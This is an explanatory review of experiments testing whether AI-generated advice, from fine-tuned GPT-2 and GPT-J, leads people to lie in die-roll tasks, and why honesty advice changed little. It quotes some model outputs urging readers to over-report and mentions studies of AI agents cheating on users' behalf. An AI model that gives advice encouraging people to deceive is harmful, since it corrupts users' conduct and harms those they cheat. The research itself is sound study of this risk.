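# How readily people act on AI advice to be dishonest

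## How experiments measure lying and the use of advice

Experiments on AI advice and dishonesty test whether people lie or break rules more often when an AI system encourages them to, whether they become more honest when it encourages honesty, and whether knowing that the adviser is a machine makes a difference. Economists and psychologists have run them since 2021. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a short text and then make a decision in which a lie would earn them money. Some read dishonesty-promoting advice, which encourages them to misreport for gain, while others read honesty-promoting advice, which encourages them to report truthfully. Researchers measure the effect of the advice by comparing these groups with a baseline group that reads no advice.

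The methods come from two older, largely separate fields. Behavioural ethics, which studies how people act when breaking a moral rule would benefit them, supplied ways to measure lying without identifying individual liars. Research on advice-taking supplied measures of how far people move towards someone else's recommendation.

Research on AI advice and dishonesty measures three distinct outcomes: what people do when money is at stake, what they say they would do in an imagined situation, and how they judge an act morally. The same person may condemn a lie, sincerely predict never telling it, and then tell it to earn three pounds. Much of the research uses the die-roll task, which measures what people do for money.

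### The die-roll task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, described the task and ran it with students in Zurich. It takes a few minutes:

1. The participant reads that the roll of a die will set a payment, and that only the first roll counts.
2. The participant rolls the die in private. In Zurich the experimenters stayed out of the room. They also invited people to roll again as often as they liked, officially to check that the die was fair, so that nobody had to worry about which number was left facing up on the desk.
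3. The participant types in a number and collects the matching sum.

In Zurich, a report of one to five earned that many Swiss francs and a six earned nothing. Later versions usually drop the exception for sixes. *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) adapted the task to test AI advice and paid 50 pence per point, so a six earned the maximum of £3. The explanation below assumes that version.

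Nobody can tell whether a given participant lied, since someone who reports a six may have actually rolled it. But honest reports from a large group would average about 3.5, and about one in six would be a six. Higher figures are a sign that some participants lied. Because the rolls are secret, participants also needn't fear being caught, so any remaining honesty must come from their own reluctance to lie.

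The share of sixes gives an estimate of how many people told the most profitable lie. Assume that nobody who rolls a six reports a lower number. The reported sixes then consist of the genuine ones, from a sixth of the group, and false ones from the remaining five sixths. The share of people who rolled another number but reported a six is:

(observed share of sixes − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

In an invented example, 300 people each roll a die and 90 report a six, where chance would produce 50. The observed share is 0.30. Subtracting 0.167 leaves 0.133, and dividing by 0.833 gives 0.16. Counting people gives the same answer, because the 40 extra sixes must have come from the 250 people who rolled something else. So at least 16% of those who did not roll a six claimed one. The figure is a minimum because, if a few people who rolled a six reported a lower number, more than 40 others must have lied to bring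 the total up to 90. It also leaves out anyone who rolled a two and reported a four.

The estimate is imprecise because the number of genuine sixes varies by chance. In about 95 out of 100 groups of this size, that number would fall between 37 and 63, so the share of false claims in the example could be anywhere from roughly 11% to 20%. Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, developed a correction for this sampling error that puts lower and upper bounds on the proportion of liars. The problem is worse in an advice experiment than in a simple count, because researchers compare two groups and chance affects both. If the groups are small, a few lucky rolls can look like an effect of advice.

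The Zurich results show why a single "share of liars" is a crude summary. Among 389 first-time participants, 35% reported the best-paying number, which the formula converts to 22%. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi treat that as an upper limit on the share of people who would always claim the maximum, because someone who changed a four to a five might not have been willing to change a one to a five. Only 6.4% reported the number that paid nothing. Honest people roll every number equally often, so even if everyone who reported that number was honest, at most six times 6.4%, or 39%, of the group was fully honest.

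That leaves many people in between, and some of them evidently lied without claiming the highest payoff. The second-best number made up 27% of reports, well above the sixth expected from honest reporting, and a mixture of only honest people and maximal liars could not have produced that. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these partial liars want the money but also want to keep seeing themselves as honest and not greedy. A small side experiment supports the idea that the rule to report the roll holds people back. When 34 students could choose their payment with no die involved, 85% took the full five francs.

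In Zurich, neither tripling the stakes nor preventing the experimenters from learning who had reported what made much difference. Familiarity with the task mattered more. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share reporting one of the two best-paying numbers rose from 52% to 77%. A one-off measurement may therefore understate how much people lie in a situation they know well.

### The two-player version

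Much everyday dishonesty needs an accomplice. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) adapted the die-roll task for two players. Player A rolls in private and reports a number. Player B sees that report, then rolls in private and reports a number too. If the reports match, each player earns that number in euros; otherwise neither earns anything. Honest players would match in one round out of six (16.7%), whatever number A reported.

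Twenty pairs played twenty rounds each and reported a match in 81.5% of them. People who played both parts alone reported a match in 55% of rounds. Half of the B players reported a match in every round, which honest rolling would essentially never produce.

B players also seem to have followed A's example. Five A players reported a six all twenty times, and all five of their partners then reported a match all twenty times. Only five of the other fifteen B players did so. Weisel and Shalvi interpret A's blatant reports as an invitation to lie. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one person's conduct can make another feel free to lie, even without advice.

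The basic pattern has held up in at least one repetition. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) reports that Wouda and colleagues reran the main condition and obtained a similar but weaker result. The wider literature on joint lying is now large. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants across 21 tasks.

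### How much people lie

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), the broadest review of individual lying, combined 565 experiments and about 44,000 choices. About a quarter of the experiments used die-roll tasks, in which people reported an average of 4.24 on a six-sided die. Honest reports would average 3.5. The review also expresses this result as about 30% of the distance from complete honesty to everyone claiming a six ((4.24 − 3.5) ÷ (6 − 3.5)).

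Gerlach and colleagues estimate that 52% of people lied at all. The estimate assumes that nobody lies to report a one, the lowest-paying roll. If 8% of a group report a one when 17% should have rolled it, then about half of the people who rolled a one must have reported something better. Gerlach and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound, because people who roll a one have the most to gain from lying.

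Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that an estimate based on so small a part of the data is noisy. One study in the review had 60 students toss a coin four times and paid them for each tail. Only about four students should have seen no tails. None reported that result, so the review counted every participant as a liar. Gerlach and colleagues acknowledged the weakness in their reply, corrected some coding errors and excluded the studies in which too few people would have seen the lowest outcome. These changes moved the estimate only to 50%.

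Data Colada's deeper objection is that the average depends on which studies researchers happened to run, which is harder to fix. The pool includes German students playing for cash and twelve Franciscan nuns, who showed no sign of lying to their own advantage. Gerlach and colleagues largely accept this objection. Nobody should treat the average of 4.24 as a constant of human behaviour, but it is still useful as a rough check on whether a baseline group looks ordinary.

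Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of selective publication in almost all their measures, and the standard corrections lower the average report for die-roll tasks. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, extracted 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles in their review. He estimates that only 38% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repetition, with an uncertainty range of 26% to 49%. The tests were of hypotheses about dishonest behaviour, such as whether some circumstance raises or lowers it. His result therefore casts little doubt on the finding that groups over-report, but more on claims that a particular intervention changes lying, such as "advice makes people lie more". For such claims, it matters a lot whether researchers use large samples and register their analysis plans before collecting data.

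Lying about a die roll seems to reflect something about a person that persists outside the laboratory. Leib and colleagues point to two findings that suggest this. Dai and colleagues linked lying in the task to travelling on public transport without paying, and Hanna and Wang linked it to absence from work without a reason.

But these are correlations between people, and they do not establish that advice which raises die-roll reports would also raise fare-dodging among its readers. The stakes in the task are a few pounds, and lying takes money only from a research budget. The amount of lying also varies with the setting. Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. The difference between two groups in the same experiment is a more reliable guide than the amount of lying in either group.

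### Measuring the use of advice

Psychologists who study advice generally use a setup called the judge–advisor system. An adviser makes a recommendation to a "judge", who makes the decision and is free to ignore the advice. From here on, "advisee" refers to the judge.

In many of these studies the decision is a numerical estimate. The advisee makes a first guess, sees the adviser's number and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice expresses how far the advisee moved:

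(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised estimate − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a bridge is 400 metres long, hears an adviser say 600, and settles on 460. The advisee has moved 60 of the 200 metres towards the adviser's number, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the advisee ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway to the adviser's number, and 1 that they adopted it.

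People tend to give their own opinion more weight than the advice they receive, which researchers call egocentric discounting. This may be because they know the reasons behind their own view but not the adviser's, because they start from their own estimate and adjust too little, or because they think they are the better judge. Discounting grows when the advice is far from the person's first opinion. It shrinks when the question is hard, when the adviser appears to be an expert, and when the person has asked or paid for the advice. Participants in the experiment by Leib and colleagues neither asked nor paid for the advice, which appeared before they reported their roll. Based on advice research in general, one would expect them to give it little weight.

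Algorithm aversion means relying less on advice because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation means relying on it more for that reason. To detect either, researchers need to keep the advice the same and vary only who or what the advisee believes it came from.

Whether people follow or resist AI advice seems to depend on the subject. Leib and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people readily relied on AI for numerical estimates, data analysis and directions, but were reluctant to use it for ethical decisions, such as parole. People might also resist AI advice to lie for money, but the earlier work on AI advice that Leib and colleagues cite asked people for their preferences about hypothetical scenarios. Stating such a preference has no financial consequences, and people may not act on it when they can earn money by following the AI's advice.

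The weight of advice is poorly suited to the die-roll task. People estimating the length of a bridge want the right answer, and an adviser may know something that helps. In the die-roll task, people already know what they rolled and the adviser never saw the die, so the advice can only affect whether they are willing to report the true number.

The formula's arithmetic also fails. The experimenters never see the roll, so they have no starting point to enter. Even if they could see it, the formula would divide by zero for an advisee who rolled a six and read advice to report a six. One who rolled a three and reported a six would score a full 1, though they might have told the same lie without any advice. One who rolled a two and reported a four would score 0.5, which would normally indicate a compromise between two opinions but here reflects a smaller lie. For a choice between honesty and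 money, researchers therefore compare the average report, or the share of sixes, between the group that read the advice and the group that did not.

### Four roles a machine can play

Giving advice is only one of the ways in which a machine might affect someone's honesty. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, reviewed the evidence and sorted it by the social role that the machine takes on:

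- As a role model, it behaves in some way that people observe and copy. A trader might imitate the manipulative strategy of a trading algorithm.
- As an adviser, it recommends a course of action and leaves the decision to the person.
- As a partner, it acts together with the person for a shared gain, much as the players do in the two-player die-roll task.
- As a delegate, it carries out the task on the person's behalf. The person may have named only a goal, such as higher sales, and never asked how the machine would reach it.

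Köbis and colleagues call role models and advisers "influencers", because they influence what people consider acceptable, and partners and delegates "enablers", because they help people act on selfish wishes they already have. In 2021 they judged the enablers more worrying. They found little sign that adults conform to machines as they do to other people, and the evidence concerned only non-moral matters. For advice, they had one large experiment, in which AI and human advisers corrupted people about equally. A delegate, by contrast, lets its users keep their distance from the victim, remain vague about what happened, and blame it for the outcome.

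This ranking rested on limited evidence. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that much of their section on partners is speculation, and their case about delegates relies heavily on how people behave when they delegate to other people. Direct experiments on delegation to AI came later. By their account, nobody had yet documented a machine giving unethical advice when they wrote. They still thought advisers could do harm, because a machine that influences people no more than a human does on any one occasion can noticeably change behaviour if it advises enough of them. They noted that more than 100 million people were already using voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

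## What dishonesty-promoting advice did to die-roll reports

The main evidence that AI advice can make people lie more comes from two experiments by one team. The first, reported in 2021, used the two-player die-roll task. The second, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2023, used a newer language model and the simpler one-player task. In both experiments, people who read AI-generated advice to lie reported higher numbers than people who read no advice, and human-written advice had about the same effect.

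### The 2021 experiment

For *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues paid 395 people to write advice for players of the die-roll task. Some writers could earn a bonus if a player reported honestly, and others if the player reported a six. The researchers used these texts to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which then generated both honesty-promoting and dishonesty-promoting advice.

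Another 1,572 people took part in the task itself. Only Player A, who reported first, read advice. When the two reports matched, each player earned between $0.50 for a pair of ones and $3 for a pair of sixes.

Players who read no advice reported an average die roll of 4.22. Those who read dishonesty-promoting advice from GPT-2, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it, reported an average of 4.99. The difference of 0.77 points, or 18%, is about half the standard deviation of individual reports. Leib and colleagues detected no difference between the effects of AI-generated and human-written advice.

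In this version of the task, Player A has an extra reason to lie. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* explains that the two players rely on each other, and that a high report from A raises the sum that both can earn. So A can think of a lie as a favour to B. The advice may have worked partly through this wish to help, and the 2021 experiment cannot separate it from the wish for money. In the one-player task there is no partner to help, so only the wish for money remains.

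### Producing the advice

For the 2023 experiment, Leib and colleagues recruited 367 advisers through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each adviser received £1.27, read a description of the one-player task, and wrote advice for someone about to do it. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser to one of two bonus schemes. Advisers in one scheme could earn £3 if the reader reported the true roll, while those in the other could earn £3 if the reader reported a six, whatever the roll had been.

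The advice had to be at least 50 words long, in full English sentences and in the adviser's own words, and it had to concern the decision about what to report. Advisers could not mention their own bonus, since readers might then have lied as a favour to them. They also could not mention specific numbers, because a model trained on texts full of numbers might have included random ones in its own advice. To encourage advisers to follow these rules, the researchers offered £10 to one adviser drawn at random, provided that the text complied.

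All rolls in the main experiment were private, so Leib and colleagues could not tell whether an individual participant had lied. To award the £3 bonuses, they picked four of the advisers' texts at random and gave them to four separate participants, who saw their roll on a computer screen. The researchers knew these rolls and could pay the four advisers accordingly.

The AI texts came from GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. It had learned to predict the next word from more than 800 gigabytes of text. The researchers then fine-tuned it, training it further on small collections of human texts that followed the rules. They did this separately for the honesty-promoting and dishonesty-promoting texts. Too little fine-tuning would have produced gibberish, and too much would have produced near copies of the human texts, so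 the researchers saved the model at five stages and chose the fourth. They then prompted it to write advice for the die-rolling game and collected 302 texts, about half promoting honesty and half promoting dishonesty.

Human and AI texts went through the same screening:

1. The researchers removed texts of more than 100 words and drew 100 at random from each of the four kinds (human or AI, honesty-promoting or dishonesty-promoting).
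2. Two coders, who did not know which kind they were reading, judged whether each text was coherent, contained clear advice and followed the rules, and whether it encouraged honesty or dishonesty. A text stayed in only if it met every criterion and the coders agreed.
3. Texts also needed a score of at least 50 out of 100 from Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker.
4. From those that remained, the researchers drew 20 of each kind at random, or 80 in total.

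About 79% of the AI-written texts passed the quality check, compared with 57% of the human-written texts promoting honesty and 65% of those promoting dishonesty. GPT-J probably benefited from having learned only from texts that followed the rules.

Even so, the AI texts were often clumsy. Several mentioned other players, though there were none. They made the simple arguments that lying pays, nobody will know, and it is only a game. One contained the tip "Add a few points to it and you're good to go". A human adviser wrote that "there is a time to be honest and this is not it".

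### The nine groups and the main result

Another 1,817 people from Prolific did the die-roll task for £1.20 plus a possible bonus. Before starting, they had to show they understood that the bonus depended on the number they reported, not the number they rolled. Everyone outside the baseline group then read one of the 80 texts. Participants rolled a die at home or Google's virtual die and typed in a number. Each point was worth 50 pence, but only one participant in ten, chosen at random, would receive the bonus.

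Leib and colleagues randomly divided the participants into nine groups of between 185 and 225 people. One group was the baseline, and the other eight covered every combination of three conditions, with the advice varying by whether it encouraged honesty or dishonesty, whether a human or GPT-J had written it, and whether readers knew which. Readers who did not know the source were told only that a human and GPT-J were equally likely to have written the advice.

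The table shows the baseline and the two groups that read dishonesty-promoting advice without knowing its source. Disclosing the source made no detectable difference, and honesty-promoting advice left reports close to the baseline. The last column gives each group's result from the formula for false sixes.

| Group | People | Average report | Excess over the honest average of 3.5 | Reported sixes | Minimum share of those who did not roll a six but claimed one |
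|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 213 | 3.99 | 0.49 | 44 (20.7%) | 5% |
| AI advice to lie | 225 | 4.60 | 1.10 | 73 (32.4%) | 19% |
| Human advice to lie | 185 | 4.59 | 1.09 | 72 (38.9%) | 27% |

AI advice raised the average report by 0.61 points. The uncertainty range runs from 0.33 to 0.89, so the effect is clearly positive, though its size is uncertain. For comparison, among people who read advice, men reported about 0.19 points more than women after adjusting for other factors. The effect of advice was about 0.42 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the 0.52 found in 2021. Some difference is expected because the two experiments used different tasks, models and participants.

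The average reports after AI and human advice were almost identical, but the uncertainty range for the difference extends almost 0.3 points in either direction. AI advice could therefore be weaker or stronger than human advice by up to about half the effect of the advice itself without the experiment detecting it. The shares of sixes look further apart, at 32.4% and 38.9%, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The experiment does rule out the possibility that GPT-J's advice had only a small fraction of the effect of human advice.

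Each text had only about ten readers in each group, too few to show which arguments worked best.

### What a 15% rise means

The average report rose from 3.99 to 4.60, which Leib and colleagues describe as a 15.3% increase. That percentage is a poor measure of lying because most of the 3.99 comes from the die. If the faces ran from 101 to 106 and people lied in exactly the same way, the averages would be 103.99 and 104.60, and the same change in behaviour would be a rise of 0.6%.

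The excess over 3.5, the average expected from honest reports, is more informative. It more than doubled, from 0.49 in the baseline group to 1.10 in the group that read AI advice. Honest reporting would have produced an average claim of £1.75. The baseline group claimed about £2.00 and the advice group about £2.30, so the average overclaim rose from roughly 25 pence to 55 pence.

Gerlach and colleagues measure dishonesty on a scale from 0%, where everyone reports honestly, to 100%, where everyone claims a six. On this scale, the baseline group scored 20% and the AI-advice group scored 44%. The die-roll studies in their review averaged about 30%, so the baseline group was somewhat more honest than usual, and the advice raised dishonesty well above the usual level.

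The claim that the excess "more than doubled" is less certain than the difference of 0.61 points, because it depends on dividing by the baseline group's excess, which is small and was measured imprecisely. That excess could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. Adding 0.61 would roughly triple the first figure but not quite double the second.

False claims of a six were also more common after AI advice. At least 19% of people who had not rolled a six claimed one, compared with at least 5% without advice. Allowing for chance in the number of genuine sixes, the share who made this false claim was between 14% and 23% in the AI-advice group and between 0% and 10% in the baseline group. The baseline group reported 44 sixes, which is within the range of 25 to 46 that 213 honest people would usually roll. The clearer evidence of dishonesty in that group is its average report, which was well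 above the 3.5 expected from honest reports.

Two thirds of those who read AI advice to lie did not report a six, which would have earned them the largest payment. Some of them may still have followed the advice, because eight of the 20 AI texts recommended reporting a higher number than the real one without specifying the highest. Someone who read such a text, rolled a two and reported a four did what it recommended. A few other texts were ambiguous, such as one that recommended reporting "the highest number you see", which for a single roll is the number actually rolled.

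Many people also seem to have told these smaller lies. Excluding sixes, reports averaged about 3.9 after AI advice, whereas honest reports from one to five would average 3. Some of this gap would arise if people who falsely reported a six had mostly rolled low numbers, because those rolls would be missing from the average. But even if they had all rolled a one, the remaining reports would average only about 3.5 if they were honest. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found partial lying in Zurich without any advice, and people evidently still do it when explicitly encouraged to lie.

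These figures do not show whom the advice changed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of AI and lie detection, points out that the design does not reveal whether a given participant would have lied without the advice. The average would rise if the advice led otherwise honest readers to lie, but also if it led readers who would have lied anyway to tell bigger lies.

### When advisers and readers earned the same

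The bonus scheme may have made the advice unusually one-sided. Advisers in the dishonesty condition, whose texts were used to fine-tune GPT-J, earned their £3 only if the reader reported a six, so they had no reason to recommend anything more moderate. To test whether this mattered, Leib and colleagues recruited another 207 advisers and matched their pay to the reader's, so that both could earn £2 if the reader reported a four, for example. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the new texts and ran four more groups, with 793 readers in total.

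This time nobody told the advisers whether to encourage honesty or lying, and the screening kept both kinds of advice. In the final selection, 16 of the 20 human texts and 11 of the 20 AI texts encouraged lying. The human advisers stood to gain if readers lied, but most of those whose texts were selected evidently chose to encourage lying without being told to.

Among people who did not know the source of the advice, the average report was 4.57 after human advice and 4.26 after AI advice. Among those who knew the source, it was 4.47 after human advice and 4.56 after AI advice. All of these averages except the 4.26 were clearly above the baseline of 3.99. A gap as large as the one between 4.26 and the baseline would arise by chance alone about seven times in 100, more often than the usual cutoff of five in 100.

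Leib and colleagues conclude that their main result does not depend on how they paid the advisers. That seems right, though the groups are hard to compare because they read different mixtures of advice. If honest texts have no effect and dishonest ones add about 0.6 points, as in the main experiment, the average report should be about 4.3 when 11 of the 20 texts are dishonest and about 4.5 when 16 are. Three of the four results are close to these predictions. The fourth, 4.56 for AI advice from a known source, is higher, but not by more than chance could explain. So the weak result in one group is probably due to the honest advice mixed into it, and gives little reason to doubt the effect of advice to lie.

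### The 2025 reproduction

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, checked the 2023 results on behalf of the Institute for Replication, an organisation that re-examines published research. They applied the same procedures to the original data and obtained the same main estimates. They also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and the results remained statistically significant.

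Despite their report's title, Deer and colleagues re-analysed the original data rather than running a new experiment. Their work makes it unlikely that the result comes from a coding error or one convenient choice of analysis, but it cannot show whether different people would respond to the advice in the same way. If the original groups differed by chance, that difference would also appear in the re-analysis.

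In a larger project led by the same institute, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) reproduced more than 85% of the published claims they examined from the original data, so passing that part of the check is normal. When they varied the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and pointed in the same direction. The more informative part of Deer and colleagues' report is therefore their finding that the results were stable under alternative analyses.

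Bartoš estimated that only 38% of significant results in dishonesty research would be significant again if the studies were repeated with new participants. The effect of dishonesty-promoting advice is more likely to replicate than the average result in the field, because the researchers registered their plan and target sample size in advance and the estimated effect is about four times its standard error, where two is the usual threshold for significance. The 2021 experiment adds some support, since it found a similar effect with different participants, another model and another version of the task, but the same team ran both experiments.

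No published study appears to have repeated the 2023 design with new participants and a more recent model. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes later die-roll experiments in which participants instructed an AI agent to report on their behalf. Those experiments test whether people will have AI cheat for them, rather than whether AI advice can persuade them to cheat.

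### Why the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere

In 2021 Leib and colleagues suggested that their result was probably a lower bound on AI's ability to corrupt people, because advice can be tailored to its reader. But other features of the experiments probably made people easier to influence than they would be elsewhere. The experiments can be compared with an example from the 2023 paper by Leib and colleagues, in which someone uses an AI to fill out a tax return and it encourages them to cheat.

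Participants in the experiment read a short piece of advice that they had not asked for and could not reply to, and different people received the same text. Someone who asks an AI about their taxes can describe their circumstances, raise a worry and get an answer to it. People also tend to give more weight to advice they have requested. These differences could make the effect of real advice larger. But a person who asks an AI how to hide income may already intend to do so, in which case the advice would change their behavior less.

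GPT-J was also far weaker than the models people use in 2026. A current model could argue more persuasively for lying, if it was willing to do so at all, but the experiment offers little guidance on how much difference this would make. Across all the advice groups, participants who read texts with better grammar scores reported slightly higher rolls. This comparison cannot show that better-written advice to lie is more corrupting, because it includes the honesty-promoting texts, where better writing should have lowered reports if it made advice more persuasive.

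On the other hand, screening removed incoherent and unclear texts, so the experiment did not measure the effect of GPT-J's unfiltered output. Leib and colleagues suggest that future work skip the screening to find the lower limit of the effect. Participants also decided right after reading the advice, before its influence could fade. The researchers themselves supplied the advice and introduced it as help with the decision, which some participants may have taken as a sign that the researchers would not mind a lie.

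Two further features of the task probably made the effect larger than it would be for a tax return. First, lying had no identifiable victim. The researchers told participants that the bonus came from the research budget, and it is easy to feel that losing a pound would do that budget little harm. Second, participants ran no risk of being caught, because the researchers could not see the roll. They had also promised that behaviour in the task would not affect participants' standing on Prolific. Any claim in the AI texts that nobody would know was therefore true. The same claim about a tax return could be false, and a reader who could be fined would have good reason to doubt it.

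The small stakes could have made people either more or less willing to follow the advice. The most anyone could gain by lying was £2.50, for reporting a six after rolling a one. With only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the bonus, that lie was worth 25 pence on average. So little money gives people a weak reason to follow the advice, but it also makes the lie feel trivial. In Zurich, tripling the stakes made little difference to how much people lied, but participants there received no advice to lie, and even the tripled sums were far smaller than what many people could save by cheating on their taxes.

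## Why advice to be honest changed so little

Advice to be honest had no measurable effect in either experiment. In 2023, people who read such advice from GPT-J without knowing its source reported an average of 4.00, against 3.99 in the baseline group. Advice written by humans did little better, with an average report of 3.92. In the 2021 experiment, Leib and colleagues found an average of 4.22 both with GPT-2's advice to be honest and with no advice.

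Leib and colleagues conclude that AI advice can corrupt people but does not make them more honest. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the experiments were too small to detect a moderate improvement in honesty.

### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

The baseline group in 2023 over-reported by 0.49 points on average, so honesty-promoting advice could not have reduced over-reporting by more than that. The 95% uncertainty range for the effect of AI advice runs from a fall of 0.28 points to a rise of 0.31. A fall of 0.28 points would have eliminated slightly more than half of the lying.

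Three other groups read honesty-promoting advice, either from humans or from an AI whose role the researchers disclosed, and averaged between 3.9 and 4.1. Combining all four groups, about 800 people in total, puts the effect between a fall of 0.24 points and a rise of 0.21, so the advice could still have cut lying by about half. The extra readers narrowed this range only a little because the comparison depends on the same 213 people in the baseline group. Chance variation in their rolls and choices alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 0.2 points in either direction.

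These limits are slightly too high because they treat the baseline excess of 0.49 points as exact. A baseline group that happened to report unusually low numbers could hide a benefit of the advice, but the usual amount of lying would then be greater than 0.49 points. Allowing for this lowers the largest plausible reduction to roughly 50% for AI advice from an undisclosed source and 40% for the four groups combined.

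People lied more in the 2021 experiment (0.72 points), which left more room for a reduction, but its groups were also small, so a reduction of nearly half could have gone undetected there too. Researchers would need about 2,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in lying in the 2023 task.

Advice to lie clearly moved the average report by more points than advice to be honest, but the average also had further to rise than to fall. It could have risen by 2.01 points before everyone claimed a six, and AI advice to lie moved it 30% of that distance. If honesty-promoting advice had moved the average 30% of the way down to 3.5, it would have fallen by only 0.15 points, well within the uncertainty range. So readers may have been no more resistant to advice to be honest than to advice to lie.

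### Possible explanations

Advice to be honest may have changed little because participants had little room to become more honest. This is especially clear in the share of sixes, which was 20.7% without advice, 21.9% after AI advice to be honest and 19.3% after human advice to be honest. Even without advice, the share was within the range that honest people would usually produce. Other groups had even less room to improve. In two studies in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, about 95% of participants who reported their own die rolls did so honestly. If lack of room is the main reason, advice to be honest should work better in tasks where more people cheat.

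Leib and colleagues emphasise self-interest, arguing that people adopt AI advice when it agrees with what they already want. People can use advice to lie as an excuse for taking more money, but they give up money if they follow advice to be honest. On this account, the same advice to be honest should be more effective when honesty costs them nothing.

Another possible reason is that the people most receptive to an appeal for honesty would have reported truthfully anyway. To test this, researchers would have to check whether people who cheated before the advice stopped after it, but they cannot tell who cheated when the die rolls are private.

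Participants may have learned nothing new from the advice. Without any advice, they already considered over-reporting fairly inappropriate, rating its appropriateness 25 out of 100 on average. Leib and colleagues found an average of 22 after AI advice to be honest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice also made little difference to how common or justifiable people thought over-reporting was. If general appeals fail for this reason, a message that states a specific rule or consequence should work better.

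Many of the texts were also unconvincing. About a third of the 20 AI texts said that cheats might be caught or penalised, although readers rolled the die in private. One said that "the computer can see everything". Another urged honesty while pointing out that nobody would see the number. Some human texts had the same problem. One asked for a truthful report, then explained that any number would be accepted without penalty. Readers who recognised a threat as false may have dismissed the rest of the advice.

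Honesty-promoting advice did reduce guilt. Participants who read it rated their guilt after the task at an average of 4 out of 100, compared with 8 for those who received no advice. Leib and colleagues had suggested that such advice could reassure people who pass up the chance to profit from a lie. Such reassurance would fit the idea that the advice mainly affects people who are already honest, though lower guilt could also reflect a small reduction in lying that didn't show up in the die-roll reports.

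### Moral reminders

Research without AI provides some tests of these explanations. One well-known experiment, by Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), seemed to show that a reminder could eliminate cheating. They asked 229 participants to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. The participants then had a few minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving.

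Some participants kept their worksheets, so nobody could check their claims. In this group, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, while those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who had to hand in their worksheets solved about three grids whichever list they had written. It looked as if people cheated after thinking about books but not after thinking about the commandments.

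In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a plan registered in advance, and did not reproduce the result. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 of the laboratories. Among students who could cheat, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who recalled books, with an uncertainty range from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The original study had found 1.45 fewer.

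But the replication had very little cheating for a reminder to prevent. Among students who listed books, those who could cheat claimed 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 more in the original. The replication is strong evidence against the large effect reported in 2008, but weaker evidence about whether a reminder would help where cheating is common, which is also the main uncertainty about advice to be honest.

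### Honesty pledges

A pledge asks people to promise to be honest, whereas advice only asks them to read a recommendation. A popular idea from a 2012 paper was that people would be more honest if they signed such a promise at the beginning of a form instead of the end. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports no benefit in five related experiments with 4,559 people, or in a direct repeat of one of the original experiments. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, as Mazar (2023), one of its authors, notes. The 2020 experiments compared two places to sign, so they don't show whether a pledge is better than none.

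In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested that question with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. A version of their study appeared in January 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. Participants earned money in a sorting task and then reported their income. They knew that 35% of the reported sum would go to the Red Cross as a tax, so they could keep more by reporting less. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 21 oaths or none, and those given an oath committed to it by ticking a box or typing it out.

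The table shows some of the results. Tax compliance is the share of their actual income that people reported, so 100% means complete honesty.

| Oath | Average tax compliance | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
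| Statement that misreporting is forbidden, plus the plain promise | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| "I am an honest person", plus the plain promise | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Appeal to the trust of fellow citizens, plus the plain promise | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| Oath written by ChatGPT | 87.0% | 22.3% |

After correcting for the number of oaths tested, Zickfeld and colleagues found that ten of the 21 clearly improved honesty. The most effective oath named the exact report that people were about to make. Oaths that clarified the rules also did well, while appeals to character, trust or empathy did little. This fits the idea that general appeals fail because people learn nothing new from them. But the evidence that wording matters is limited, because no oath was clearly better than the plain promise after the same correction.

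The results also count against two simple explanations of why honest advice failed. Self-interest does not make people immune to messages about honesty, since many gave up money after taking an oath. Such messages can also keep some would-be cheats honest, since the groups were assigned at random and the best oath reduced under-reporting from 31.3% to 18.5%.

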